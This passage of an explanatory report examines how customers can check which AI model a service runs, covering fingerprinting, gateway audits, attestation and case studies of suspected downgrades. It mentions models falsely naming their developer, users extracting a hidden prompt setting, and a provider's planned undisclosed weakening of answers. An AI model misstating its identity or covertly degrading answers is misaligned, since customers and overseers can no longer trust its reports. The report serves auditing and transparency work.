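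| Declared limits | The seller, in a public catalogue | A seller can misstate them, but customers can test them and archives keep old versions |
| Signed attestation | A key inside a chip | It covers only the hardware and software that the chip measured |

A reliable record may still contain little information. A seller can't easily fake a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), but dozens of models may have the same one.

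### Asking a model what it is

*Just Ask* (2026) collected self-descriptions from 41 models, and 11 of them named the wrong developer. The most common false answer was OpenAI, which five models from other companies gave. This is probably because training text from the web contains many conversations with ChatGPT, so "OpenAI" can be the most likely ending to "I am a language model made by", whoever trained the model.

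In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tried to provoke such errors by hiding the question in stories, puzzles and pictures and following up evasive replies. They held 90 or 120 conversations with each of 16 models. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of its conversations, while the best model never did. The rate can change sharply between versions of a model, from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6. Krishna and Jain suspect that models pick up false identities through distillation, but they did not test any student model against a known teacher. These rates come from trick questions, and most models probably do better when asked plainly.

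Hidden prompts are the other main cause. *Forty Questions* (2026) gave 14 models the hidden line "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." A customer who asked one of them its name would presumably get "Ava". But the models' one-word answers to 31 unrelated questions, each asked four times, still identified the right model among 94 candidates 91% of the time, compared with 100% without the line. A seller can therefore change the name a model gives with one sentence and leave most of the other evidence intact.

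Newer models seem to be better at naming themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tried to mislead four reasoning models about their identity, and the models still gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials. None gave its exact model name. A family name would not help the supplier tell Opus 5 from Opus 5.5, since both would be right to answer "Claude".

Self-description is even weaker evidence of how a service is built. A developer can at least train a model to give its own name, but a router chooses after training has ended, and the model can't observe that choice unless someone writes it into the prompt. A model can repeat a setting from its hidden prompt, such as the "juice" number that some ChatGPT users have extracted, without being able to check it. It may also describe itself using facts about other models. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists claims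 to another model's abilities as one form of identity confusion, so a model trained on articles about mixtures of experts might well describe itself as one.

### Names and bills at third-party gateways

A gateway passes requests to other firms' models and bills for them all through one account. Its software writes the model name in each response, so the gateway can run one model and name another. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten gateways without relying on that name or on the models' descriptions of themselves.

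GateScope sends 55 questions on mathematics, science, geography and recent events, and asks for each answer as a list of reasoning steps followed by a result. Classifiers trained on answers from the developers' own APIs then predict the model from features such as the number of steps, their length and whether the result is correct. On those APIs, GateScope correctly identified 96% to 98% of the answers from four well-known models. Through the gateways, the share of answers it classified as GPT-5 ranged from 13% to 97%.

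A second test used 25-turn conversations to count the system fingerprints (server configuration codes) and measure the share of input that the gateway reported reading from a cache. A third test compared each bill with the gateway's published prices. Here are the results for GPT-4o at OpenAI and at four gateways, whose names are partly hidden in the paper.

| Seller | Answers recognised as GPT-4o | Different fingerprints | Input read from cache | Overcharge |
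|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 98.2% | 1 | 48.7% | 0% |
| a\*yi | 62.2% | 4 | 4.2% | 0% |
| b\*ie | 46.9% | 2 | 15.7% | 0% |
| o\*er | 93.1% | 1 | 32.8% | 0% |
| o\*ey | 90.2% | 2 | 0% | 62.8% |

An accurate bill does not guarantee that a gateway served the right model. The gateway b\*ie charged exactly what its prices implied, but fewer than half of its answers looked like GPT-4o's. Most of o\*ey's answers did look like GPT-4o's, but it overcharged heavily for them. The billing test also used the gateways' own token counts, so a gateway that inflated its counts would have passed.

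Results for a\*yi show how hard it is to infer a cause from a symptom. In the test conversation, the user states a preference and later changes it, and the model has to recall it near the end. OpenAI's GPT-4o passed the last two checks in all five conversations, but the model served through a\*yi passed one check once and the other twice. This could be because a\*yi used a cheaper model, or because it used the right model with software that drops the early part of a long conversation to save tokens.

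*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell models to people who can't get them from the developer or can't afford to. It found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers and audited three of them, testing eight models on each. The audit used a fingerprinting tool that sends set questions and looks for the closest match to the answers in a database. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised.

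On test endpoints with known models, the same tool wrongly flagged a correctly labelled endpoint 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. At that rate, we would expect fewer than one false alarm among 24 endpoints, so the 11 failures are good evidence that something was wrong at these three services. The services were not a random sample, so the results don't give a failure rate for the whole market.

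The tool's guesses about the substitutes are less convincing. At two services, it matched the model labelled "GPT-5" to GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Yet the models at these services scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics, which a model with 9 billion weights could hardly manage. The tool may have been right that they weren't GPT-5 but wrong about which model they were.

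A correct match can also be misleading, because the service may still perform much worse than customers expect. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three services, but its average score on medical exam questions was 37%, compared with 84% through Google's API. The paper conjectures that the services ran the real model, as labelled, but with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced.

### How outsiders identified Ox Alpha

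On 20 August 2026, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter without a developer's name. Companies sometimes release models anonymously to test them before launch. Users tried about 300 times to get Ox Alpha to identify itself, but never got a credible answer. In *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, Xi (2026) used the model's declared limits and token counts instead.

Xi started with OpenRouter's catalogue of 422 models and kept the entries that matched Ox Alpha's:

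- A context window of 1,048,576 tokens left 48 entries.
- A maximum answer length of 131,072 tokens left 6.
- The same reasoning settings left 3, namely Ox Alpha itself, GLM-5.3 and an entry called "glm-latest". (GLM is a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.)

Also matching on accepted input types left one entry. Xi treats this as a strong extra signal, but the entry was probably Ox Alpha's own, because Ox Alpha listed video input and its public counterpart did not.

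Next, Xi sent the same prompts to Ox Alpha and to the candidates and compared the input token counts. Each count covers the service's hidden text as well as the prompt:

count = t(hidden text) + t(prompt)

Here t is the number of tokens in a text. If two services split text into tokens in the same way, t(prompt) is the same for both, and it disappears when an auditor subtracts one count from the other:

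difference = t(hidden text 1) − t(hidden text 2)

So if both hidden texts are fixed, the difference is the same for a five-word question and a five-page essay. The hidden text must also end with a fixed marker so that its last characters don't merge with the start of the prompt. The supplier's passage test uses the same arithmetic but compares two topics on one endpoint instead of two endpoints.

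Ox Alpha's token counts were 75 higher than those of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on both short and long prompts. Three unrelated models also seemed to match on the short prompts, and one of them, step-3.7-flash, had the same difference of 75. Over all 20 prompts, however, its difference ranged from 69 to 77, and the differences for the other two models varied similarly.

Token counts from short prompts are misleading because different tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) give nearly the same count. If one tokenizer averages 4 characters per token and another 4.2, a 12-character prompt comes to about 3 tokens with either, while a 600-character text comes to about 150 tokens with the first and 143 with the second.

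The researcher Ben Davis reported the gap before Xi, on 21 August, finding a constant 75 tokens over 25 prompts, according to 李's Chinese news report *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude*. Davis also found that four test videos used exactly as many tokens on Ox Alpha as on another GLM model. Xi mainly added the rule that a match must hold on long texts in more than one language.

On 26 August Z.ai ended the speculation. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) reported the release of the model under its real name. The next day Xi sent four of the prompts to the named model and compared the counts with the ones saved from Ox Alpha:

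| Prompt | Ox Alpha | GLM-5.3-Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, Chinese | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Short, English | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Long, Chinese | 198 | 123 | 75 |
| Long, English | 197 | 122 | 75 |

The developer had confirmed the family, GLM, and the version line, 5.3. Xi had not predicted the Flash variant. Xi had also kept dated files instead of publicly registering a sealed prediction, which the paper accepts is weaker proof. The named model readily identified itself as Z.ai's GLM, so its earlier silence came from the service's policy, not the weights.

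An operator could not have inferred the new model's design from its token counts. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash split text in the same way, but Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes very different internal structures. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, of which 40 billion are active for each token. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion, of which 18 billion are active, and arranges its attention layers differently.

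### How far declared limits can be trusted

Declared limits can change between a preview and a launch. GLM-5.3-Flash launched with a context window of 1,310,720 tokens, a quarter larger than Ox Alpha's, so an auditor comparing the two windows would have wrongly ruled out a match. Xi therefore uses archived catalogue pages to find the limits listed for each model when it first appeared.

To test whether such declarations are honest, Xi checked ten earlier anonymous releases whose developers later became known. Seven declarations matched the official limits, two were off by 0.1%, and one matched only in part. None pointed to the wrong developer. Even if the sample had been random, no failures in ten would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. It was not random, because Xi could use only releases with an archived record and a known developer. In most cases,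 the catalogue page had also already revealed part of the answer. The sample supports the modest claim that developers usually declare limits truthfully, but it can't show how often the whole method would identify an anonymous model. Ox Alpha is the only full test of that so far.

Sometimes the right result is "cannot attribute". The declared context window of an anonymous model called Aurora was 128,000 tokens, which was common at the time. This had a likelihood ratio of about 1 between any two models that shared it, so picking one would have been a guess. Another model, Big Pickle, had been anonymous for more than eight months when Xi examined it. Its declared limit fitted GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, but Xi had no usable token counts from the platform and stopped there with low to medium confidence.

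Outsiders were less cautious about Hunter Alpha, which appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026. Many developers suspected that it was V4, the next model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Hunter Alpha's size and context window matched rumours about V4, and that it gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, as DeepSeek's chatbot did. One engineer, Daniel Dewhurst, thought the way it reasoned was "probably the strongest signal". A week after the release, the phone and car maker Xiaomi announced that Hunter Alpha was an early version of its MiMo-V2-Pro (The Standard, *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*).

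The developers had compared Hunter Alpha with rumours, not with a reference sample, and models from several companies could easily have the same training cutoff. A former DeepSeek researcher runs Xiaomi's model team, which may help explain the similar reasoning style. One tester, Umur Ozkul, concluded before the announcement that the model was probably not V4, partly because it handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's existing models. For both Hunter Alpha and Ox Alpha, the token evidence was more reliable than the model's style or its description of itself.

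### Silent switches and forged counts

Token counts can also reveal a change of model under an unchanged name. Xi simulated this by switching an endpoint from GLM-5.3 to GPT-4o-mini. Before the switch, the endpoint's counts matched a GLM-5.3 reference on all five test prompts. Afterwards, they differed from the reference by between −7 and 23 tokens. An operator could run this check every day at almost no cost.

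Token counts would not reveal a switch from GLM-5.3 to GLM-5.2, however, because the two models share a tokenizer. The same could be true of Opus 5.5 and Opus 5. The supplier can check by sending the same long text to each of them by name and comparing the token counts. If the counts are equal, it will need another kind of test.

A dishonest reseller can also forge the token counts. In a second simulation, Xi ran a Kimi model under GLM-5.3's name and replaced its token counts with GLM's, so the counts matched perfectly. But when Xi asked the model what it was, it answered that it was Kimi, from the company Moonshot AI. The model's self-description, the least reliable of these records, exposed the forgery because the forger had forgotten to change it. Models give false names often enough that an answer like this is a reason to investigate, but not proof of a substitution.

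### What the operator checks in an attestation

A determined seller can forge every record so far. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, an evaluation of ways to detect substitution, calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" against sellers who hide what they do. Attestation adds a witness that the seller does not fully control, namely a signing key inside the processor. It depends on a trusted execution environment, a hardware feature that seals a running program off from the rest of the machine, including the machine's owner. In outline, it works like this:

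1. The seller publishes its program and a hash of it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The company Tinfoil, in *Launch HN*, describes putting its hashes in a public log, where customers can look them up.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes what it loads. Phala's *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter* explains that the processor's report covers the operating system and the application, while the graphics card's report covers its firmware and the program loaded on it.
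3. The program hashes the model's weights, which it needs to do only once. In the design set out in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the sealed environment signs this hash together with a random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The chips sign their reports. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system with one report from the processor and another from the NVIDIA graphics card. The signatures lead back to keys that the manufacturers control.
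5. The operator checks the signatures, compares the hashes with the published ones, and makes sure that its encrypted connection ends inside the environment that sent the report.
6. For a particular answer, the environment can also sign hashes of the question and the output. The operator recalculates both and compares them.

Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) points out that the sealed environment has to include the processor as well as the graphics card, because the processor turns the text into tokens and handles the weights.

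*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that encrypting traffic between the processor and the graphics card slows a Llama model with 8 billion weights by under 7%, and one with 70 billion by close to zero.

Several companies already sell attested services. Phala's *Private Inference* advertises a signed receipt with every response and lists OpenRouter's enterprise tier as a customer. The quality of the evidence varies, though. NEAR AI (2026), which has added an independent checking service from Intel, says that in most deployments the company running the hardware also checks the evidence, and the customer has to accept the result. The review *Is private inference real yet?* gave Tinfoil a higher grade than several other services, which got its lowest, including one that had left a way for its own staff to log in to the machine.

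Verification is harder for closed models. Customers can't rerun the calculation because they don't have the weights, and a receipt signed only by the seller still requires them to trust the seller. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that attestation moves that trust to the chip maker and works only on certain graphics cards, which rules out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

In principle, a seller could prove mathematically that it ran the right model, without revealing the weights. But existing proof systems cover a version of the model that uses whole numbers or fixed decimals. On long texts, rounding makes the ordinary model's output diverge from that version's output, and then even an honest seller cannot provide a valid proof.

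If Anthropic published hashes of the weights for Opus 5.5 and Opus 5, and ran both models in attested environments, the supplier could tell which one had answered. It would learn nothing about how either network was built, because the contents of a file can't be worked out from its hash. Without published hashes, the supplier could tell only whether the weights had changed since its last check.

### Attesting a router or a harness

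An attestation covers only the machines that take part in it. If a server proves that it runs Opus 5.5, a router in front of it could still be sending toxicology questions somewhere else. The supplier can rule this out only if the router attests its own program, the supplier can read that program, and every machine the router can forward requests to attests as well. The supplier would then know how the service is built, including any fallback, added prompt or second call to a model.

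Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, examined a real chain of this kind in a service called Venice, where a sealed gateway passes each request to an attested router, which passes it to a graphics-card server. Bednar could verify the chain through the second hop. But the gateway builds its code when it starts, and the attestation doesn't include a hash of the finished program, so an outsider can confirm that a sealed gateway exists but not exactly what it does with a request.

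### Pledges and disclosure duties

Anthropic first planned to weaken some of Fable 5's answers, but later replaced that plan with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. Even a truthful model name would not have exposed the original plan. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the episode showed how easily a company could do something similar in secret. A classifier could make a model less honest on one sensitive subject, or for one group of users, and hardly anyone else would be able to notice.

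Forethought proposes that companies promise not to alter answers through undisclosed interventions that apply only under certain conditions. They would have to disclose prominently any that they did use, and employees could reasonably blow the whistle on a breach. It also suggests a "system spec", which would describe how the whole service behaves, not just the model. Forethought calls the protection from such pledges "rather weak" and wants outside verification to follow. A system spec would be more useful to an operator than a model name, because it could mention routers and hidden prompts. Attestation could then help check that the service matched the spec.

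EU law requires some disclosure, but mostly to officials. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the developer of a closed general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that includes its architecture and number of parameters. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation, and they must keep trade secrets confidential. Companies that build the model into their own AI systems get a shorter set of documents, which also covers the architecture, subject to trade-secret protection. The public gets only a summary of the training content.

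The supplier might be entitled to the shorter set of documents if its help desk counts as an AI system of its own. But these documents describe a model, so they might not mention that the seller sends toxicology questions to a different model.

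## Suspected model downgrades whose cause was later disclosed

Companies occasionally explain what went wrong with a service after its users have already settled on their own explanation, so the two can be compared.

### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

In August 2025 a growing number of people complained that Claude's answers had got worse, while others using the same models noticed no change. Some accused Anthropic of weakening its models on purpose, and the company responded on its status page, as Willison (2025) noted on 9 September. About a week later, Anthropic gave a fuller account in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The company attributed the problem to three separate bugs and said it never lowers quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load".

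| Bug | Active in 2025 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From 5 August; main fix on 4 September | Sonnet 4 |
| Wrong settings on some chips | 25 August to 2 September | Sonnet 4, and until 28 August Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 |
| Faulty choice of tokens | From 25 or 26 August; reversed on 4 September (Haiku) and 12 September (Opus) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

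The first bug sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests, 0.8% at first, to servers that Anthropic was preparing for requests of up to a million tokens. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", so a user who was sent to the wrong server was likely to stay there for follow-up questions. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

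When 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, an outsider had almost no chance of noticing. If the right servers failed some check on 10% of requests and the wrong ones on 40% (both figures are invented), the overall failure rate would rise from 10% to 10.24%. A tester who knew the old rate would need about 120,000 requests for an 80% chance of detecting that change. With 16% of requests misrouted, the failure rate would be 14.8%, and about 340 requests would be enough. Sticky routing would also make the failures bunch together. Two requests from one session would both fail 3.4% of the time, compared with 2.2% if failures were independent. But a router with a weaker second network would cause the same bunching.

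The second bug gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. A few people who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answers, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third fault took the longest to explain. Claude calculates its probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler (the program that prepares code for a chip) could switch some steps to 32 bits to save time. Steps that should have identified the same token as most likely then sometimes identified different ones, and the most likely token was dropped. Anthropic had seen a form of this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the underlying problem and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding another fault, in which a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but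 only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Losing the top token badly degrades the output. If a network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and ten other words 0.01 each, then without "Paris" one of the ten others is certain to appear. The network computed the probabilities correctly, but the wrong answer makes the model look less capable. The fault also depended on unrelated operations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

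The foreign characters were the most informative of these symptoms. Even a much smaller network would seldom switch to Thai halfway through an English answer, so the characters pointed to a fault in the serving software. The misrouting produced no such distinctive symptom. Claude's answers just seemed temporarily worse than usual.

An outsider's best test would probably have been to send the same prompts to Claude through another company's cloud. The second and third bugs did not affect those platforms. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. If Sonnet 4 had got worse through Anthropic's API but not through Google's, a fault in Anthropic's servers would have been a much more likely cause than a change to the model on every platform. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's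 account, one commenter said the Vertex figure matched their experience.

Anthropic took weeks to find the cause of the decline in Claude's responses, even with full access to its own servers. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with a change made that day to how traffic was routed.

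The postmortem does not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests. The commenter cyanf guessed that those servers compressed their stored calculations or used sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. The servers could also have been running a separately trained version of Sonnet 4. Users who believed they were sometimes reaching a different, worse Sonnet 4 may therefore have been partly right, though wrong about the motive if Anthropic's account is accurate.

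### The same symptom in Codex

OpenAI's coding harness, Codex, had a similar episode that autumn. Complaints grew around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September 2025, and many people thought Codex was steadily getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a report by Thibault "Tibo" Sottiaux and the Codex team, describes how OpenAI's engineers investigated and found several small causes but no single large one.

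Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. More sessions were also using compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and starts again from the summary. Accuracy fell with each compaction. When the model failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted and recreated it, which could go wrong if something interrupted the process.

Another fault made answers switch language mid-sentence. In one example, an English explanation of code ends in Korean. OpenAI traced this to a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Claude had shown almost the same symptom a few weeks earlier because of wrong settings on Google-designed chips. Someone who saw foreign words in an answer could reasonably have suspected the step that chooses tokens, but could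 not have worked out which fault was responsible.

Users also complained that tasks took longer. OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved overall, but in some sessions the model was retrying tasks and allowing more time for each attempt. The delay in those sessions was real, but it was not caused by a slower server or a larger network. Users were also connecting more outside tools to Codex than before, and OpenAI's tests favoured simpler setups.

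To find all this, the engineers linked complaints to the exact hardware that had handled the requests. They also trained statistical models to predict whether users would keep using Codex, based on the hardware, software version, time of day and other details. Several suspected causes turned out to be harmless, including two extra line breaks in the text sent to the model. An operator could have noticed the change in output but lacked the records needed to trace its cause.

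### Claude Code in spring 2026

The next round of complaints about Claude concerned the harness. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default reasoning effort to high. The model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and later that it was forgetful and repetitive, chose odd tools and used up their usage limits too quickly.

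By 14 April, Fortune (2026) was describing anger that could reduce developers' goodwill towards Anthropic. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, pointed to the lower default and to "adaptive thinking", a February change that let the model decide how much to reason. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published later that month, added two more causes.

One cause was a bug in how Claude Code handled old reasoning. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, so that the model can see why it made its earlier changes. On 26 March, Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, to make them cheaper and quicker to resume. This was supposed to happen once per session, but the bug made it happen on every turn for the rest of the session. Only the latest block of reasoning was kept each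 time, so Claude continued working with less and less of the reasoning behind the task. The deletions also stopped the server from reusing stored calculations, which Anthropic believes is why users' limits ran out faster. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

The last cause was a new line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so when Anthropic released the model on 16 April, it added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had seen no harm in several weeks of internal testing. After complaints, it ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and found that the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3% on one test. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

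Anthropic had not weakened the model, although that was the natural inference. Willison (2026) summed up the disclosure by writing that the models "were not to blame". Operators could have discovered this themselves, because none of the three changes affected the API. If they had sent the same tasks to Opus 4.6 through the API, at high effort throughout, they would have found no decline and could have investigated Claude Code instead.

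Users could then have looked for each change separately. The effort setting was the easiest to check, since Claude Code showed it and let users raise it, and Anthropic had announced the new default in the program. To find the reasoning bug, a user could have given Claude the same task in two sessions and left one idle for over an hour. If Claude became forgetful only in the session left idle, the user would have had good evidence of a fault in how Claude Code resumed sessions. But few people would have thought to try this. Anthropic itself took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated changes on its own machines made the bug hard to reproduce.

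The third change would have been slow to detect from test scores. If a model passes 70% of tasks and the rate falls by 3 points, a tester needs about 3,800 tasks before the change and 3,800 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, unless the same tasks are used both times. But a 25-word limit would probably be noticeable in a few dozen messages, because their lengths would cluster just below it. Anyone who moved to Opus 4.7 on the day of its release would have had trouble telling whether the model or the instruction was responsible, since both changed together. Users who stayed on Opus 4.6 had a fairer comparison because their model stayed the same.

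By Anthropic's account, none of the three causes was active between 10 and 16 April, at least for users who had installed the update. Someone who ran the same tasks every day should have seen quality recover for those six days and then fall again, which a single lasting change to the model would not explain. Fortune published its article in the middle of those six days.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the "juice" number

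In July 2026, users reported that the "juice" number in GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden prompt had fallen from 960 to 128. They treat this number as a measure of how much reasoning the model may do, so they inferred that OpenAI had sharply cut Sol's reasoning. OpenAI called the change an experiment.

The higher number had already been reported in June, when the Korean news site Digital Today covered a claim from an account believed to belong to a leaker, Pankaj Kumar. The account had given 960 as the new value, up from 768, for a model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had not confirmed this, but it does seem to use the term "juice" internally. In the OpenAI forum thread *Confused about Codex limit usage after GPT-5.6 release (Plus plan)*, a user recalls messages from Sottiaux saying that Sol uses more tools and has a higher "juice", and so may use up more of a customer's limit.

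The number is therefore probably a real setting, and a fall in it is fair evidence that OpenAI lowered the model's reasoning effort for at least some users. But the reported drop from 960 to 128, a factor of 7.5, doesn't show that the model's reasoning fell by the same factor. *GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI's reference page for the model, lists six named effort levels, from "none" to "max", and an outsider can't tell how the juice numbers correspond to them. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the average cost per task was 4.6 times higher at Sol's highest effort setting than at its lowest. If juice were proportional to cost, the reported drop would be bigger than that whole range.

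The word "experiment" also leaves it unclear whether the change affected everyone. Companies often try a new setting on a random group of users, so some people may have seen 128 while others still saw 960. Comparing several accounts at the same hour could have revealed this. A user watching one account would have seen only a sudden drop, just as if OpenAI had changed the setting for everyone.

Several other changes that month made the effect of lower effort hard to isolate. In a 12 July post quoted by Willison (2026), Sottiaux announced changes that would make Sol "more efficient across the board" and use less of each customer's allowance. The post doesn't mention juice or an experiment, so we can't tell from it whether the efficiency changes and the reduction in effort were the same. In the same post, Sottiaux temporarily removed the five-hour usage limit from several plans and promised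 to reset everyone's usage.

That removed a gauge users had relied on. The user in the forum thread had asked Sol for a fix of about 40lines, which used about 15% of the five-hour limit. After switching back to GPT-5.5, the same user found that tasks that used to take 4% or 5% now took 9% to 12%. A higher juice value for Sol could explain Sol's heavy usage but not the increase on GPT-5.5, unless the tasks had also become harder.

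Response times were even more misleading. Lower effort should normally make answers faster, but *The 272K Reality* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the average time for a full request to Sol in Codex rose from 17.95 to 59.26 seconds between 12 and 19 July. Anyone who took a long delay as a sign of more reasoning would have concluded that effort had gone up. Vaughan blames limits in OpenAI's infrastructure for both the delays and a cut in Codex's context window from 353,400 to 258,400 tokens.

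The best test would have been to send the same questions through the API every day and record the number of reasoning tokens. But an experiment confined to ChatGPT or Codex would not have changed the API's token counts, leaving users with only the juice number as evidence.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one network and had the same price, but a set of classifiers stops Fable 5 from answering some requests. Judged by their behaviour, they could easily pass for two different models. When Anthropic launched them in June 2026, it described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity skills of any model in the world, while Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's tests of cyberattack tasks.

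Anthropic says that Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions where no classifier is triggered. An outsider who compared the two on many subjects should therefore see large differences on the few topics the classifiers cover and almost none elsewhere. That pattern would suggest a single model with filters, though a router that sent those topics to a second model would also produce it.

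When Fable 5 launched, Claude Opus 4.8 answered in its place if a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looked like an attempt at distillation. The user saw a notice each time. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic made the classifiers cautious so that it could release the model quickly and safely, accepting that they would sometimes flag harmless requests. A user who noticed weaker answers about biology and suspected a second model would have been right, but the notice would already have disclosed the switch.

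Anthropic originally planned to weaken Fable 5's answers about building frontier language models and not tell the user. It estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic set out the plan in the system card but did not mention it in the launch announcement. In the announcement, it promised to tell users about every fallback, so someone who read only that document could easily have assumed that all interventions would be visible.

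The card ties the hidden measure to frontier model development, though some press accounts describe it as a defence against distillation. Suspected distillation triggered a visible fallback from the start. The confusion may have arisen because the two concerns are related. Anthropic worried that distillation would spread Fable 5's abilities to models without proper safeguards, and direct help with building such models could do the same.

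Secrecy helps a seller in practice, because attackers can learn from visible blocks which wordings fail. Anthropic still tries to make such probing harder. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, it charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, including those about frontier model development, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

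The objection to secrecy is that a customer would pay for Fable 5, get a deliberately weakened answer and be unable to tell it from an ordinary failure. An engineer might spend days following bad advice, and a researcher might publish a false conclusion about what the model can do. After the criticism, Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible. The affected requests, which include work on distributed training systems and AI chip design, now fall back to Opus 5 with a notice.

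There seems to be no record of anyone detecting the hidden limits from Fable 5's behaviour before reading about them. The public had little chance to, since the card was available when the model launched. The limits also affected only 0.03% of traffic, so a tester sampling ordinary requests would need about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of getting even one weakened answer, and would then have to recognise it.

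A team that built language models for a living would have met weakened answers far more often. To detect the weakening, though, it would still have needed to know how well Fable 5 could do the same work without the limits. Mythos 5 would have been the obvious comparison if the limits did not apply to it too, but only a small group of approved organisations had access to it. Comparing Fable 5 with an older Claude model would not have helped much, because even a weakened Fable 5 might have been better. The team might well have concluded that Fable 5 was not very good at this kind of engineering. A signed hash of the weights could have been correct even though the answers were weakened.

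Visible fallbacks are much easier to study, although they work differently in the API, where Anthropic switches models only if the customer has set up a fallback. Without one, a blocked request returns a normal success code and a stop reason. If the laboratory supplier's help desk ran on Fable 5 and its software ignored the stop reason, staff might see missing or unfinished answers to toxicology questions and blame the model. With a fallback, the bill would show a separate charge for the Opus answer at Opus's rate. This would give the supplier good evidence of a second network without having to analyse the answers.

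### Comparing the inferences with the causes

| Case | Inference | Cause the company gave | Could users have identified it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, August 2025 | Anthropic weakened the models on purpose | Misrouted requests and two faults in generating tokens | Only in part. Foreign characters suggested a software fault, but the misrouting looked like ordinary variation. |
| Codex, autumn 2025 | Codex was in steady decline | Several small faults and changes in use | No. It took internal records. |
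| Claude Code, spring 2026 | The model had got worse | Lower default effort, lost reasoning and a limit on length | Mostly. The API could clear the model, and targeted tests could find each change. |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | OpenAI had sharply cut the model's reasoning | An experiment | In part. The juice number suggested lower effort but could not show how much lower. |
| Fable 5, visible fallback | A second model answers some requests | Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests | Yes, from the notice. |
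| Fable 5, hidden limits | None known before the card | Prompt changes, steering vectors or adapters | Very unlikely. |

Users were usually right that something had changed, but much less often right about why. These cases can't show how often suspicions of a deliberate downgrade are correct, because outsiders can check a suspicion only if the company discloses the cause. A company has much more reason to disclose a bug it has fixed than to reveal that it saved money by giving customers a weaker model.

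Disclosed cases will understate the share of deliberate downgrades if companies explain accidents more often. For example, if 60 services got worse by accident and 40 on purpose, and companies explained half of the accidents but a tenth of the deliberate cases (all invented figures), the public would read about 30 accidents and 4 deliberate downgrades. Deliberate downgrades would make up 12% of the published cases but 40% of all cases. The public record also leaves out most complaints about services that never changed, because companies rarely publish an investigation that finds nothing.

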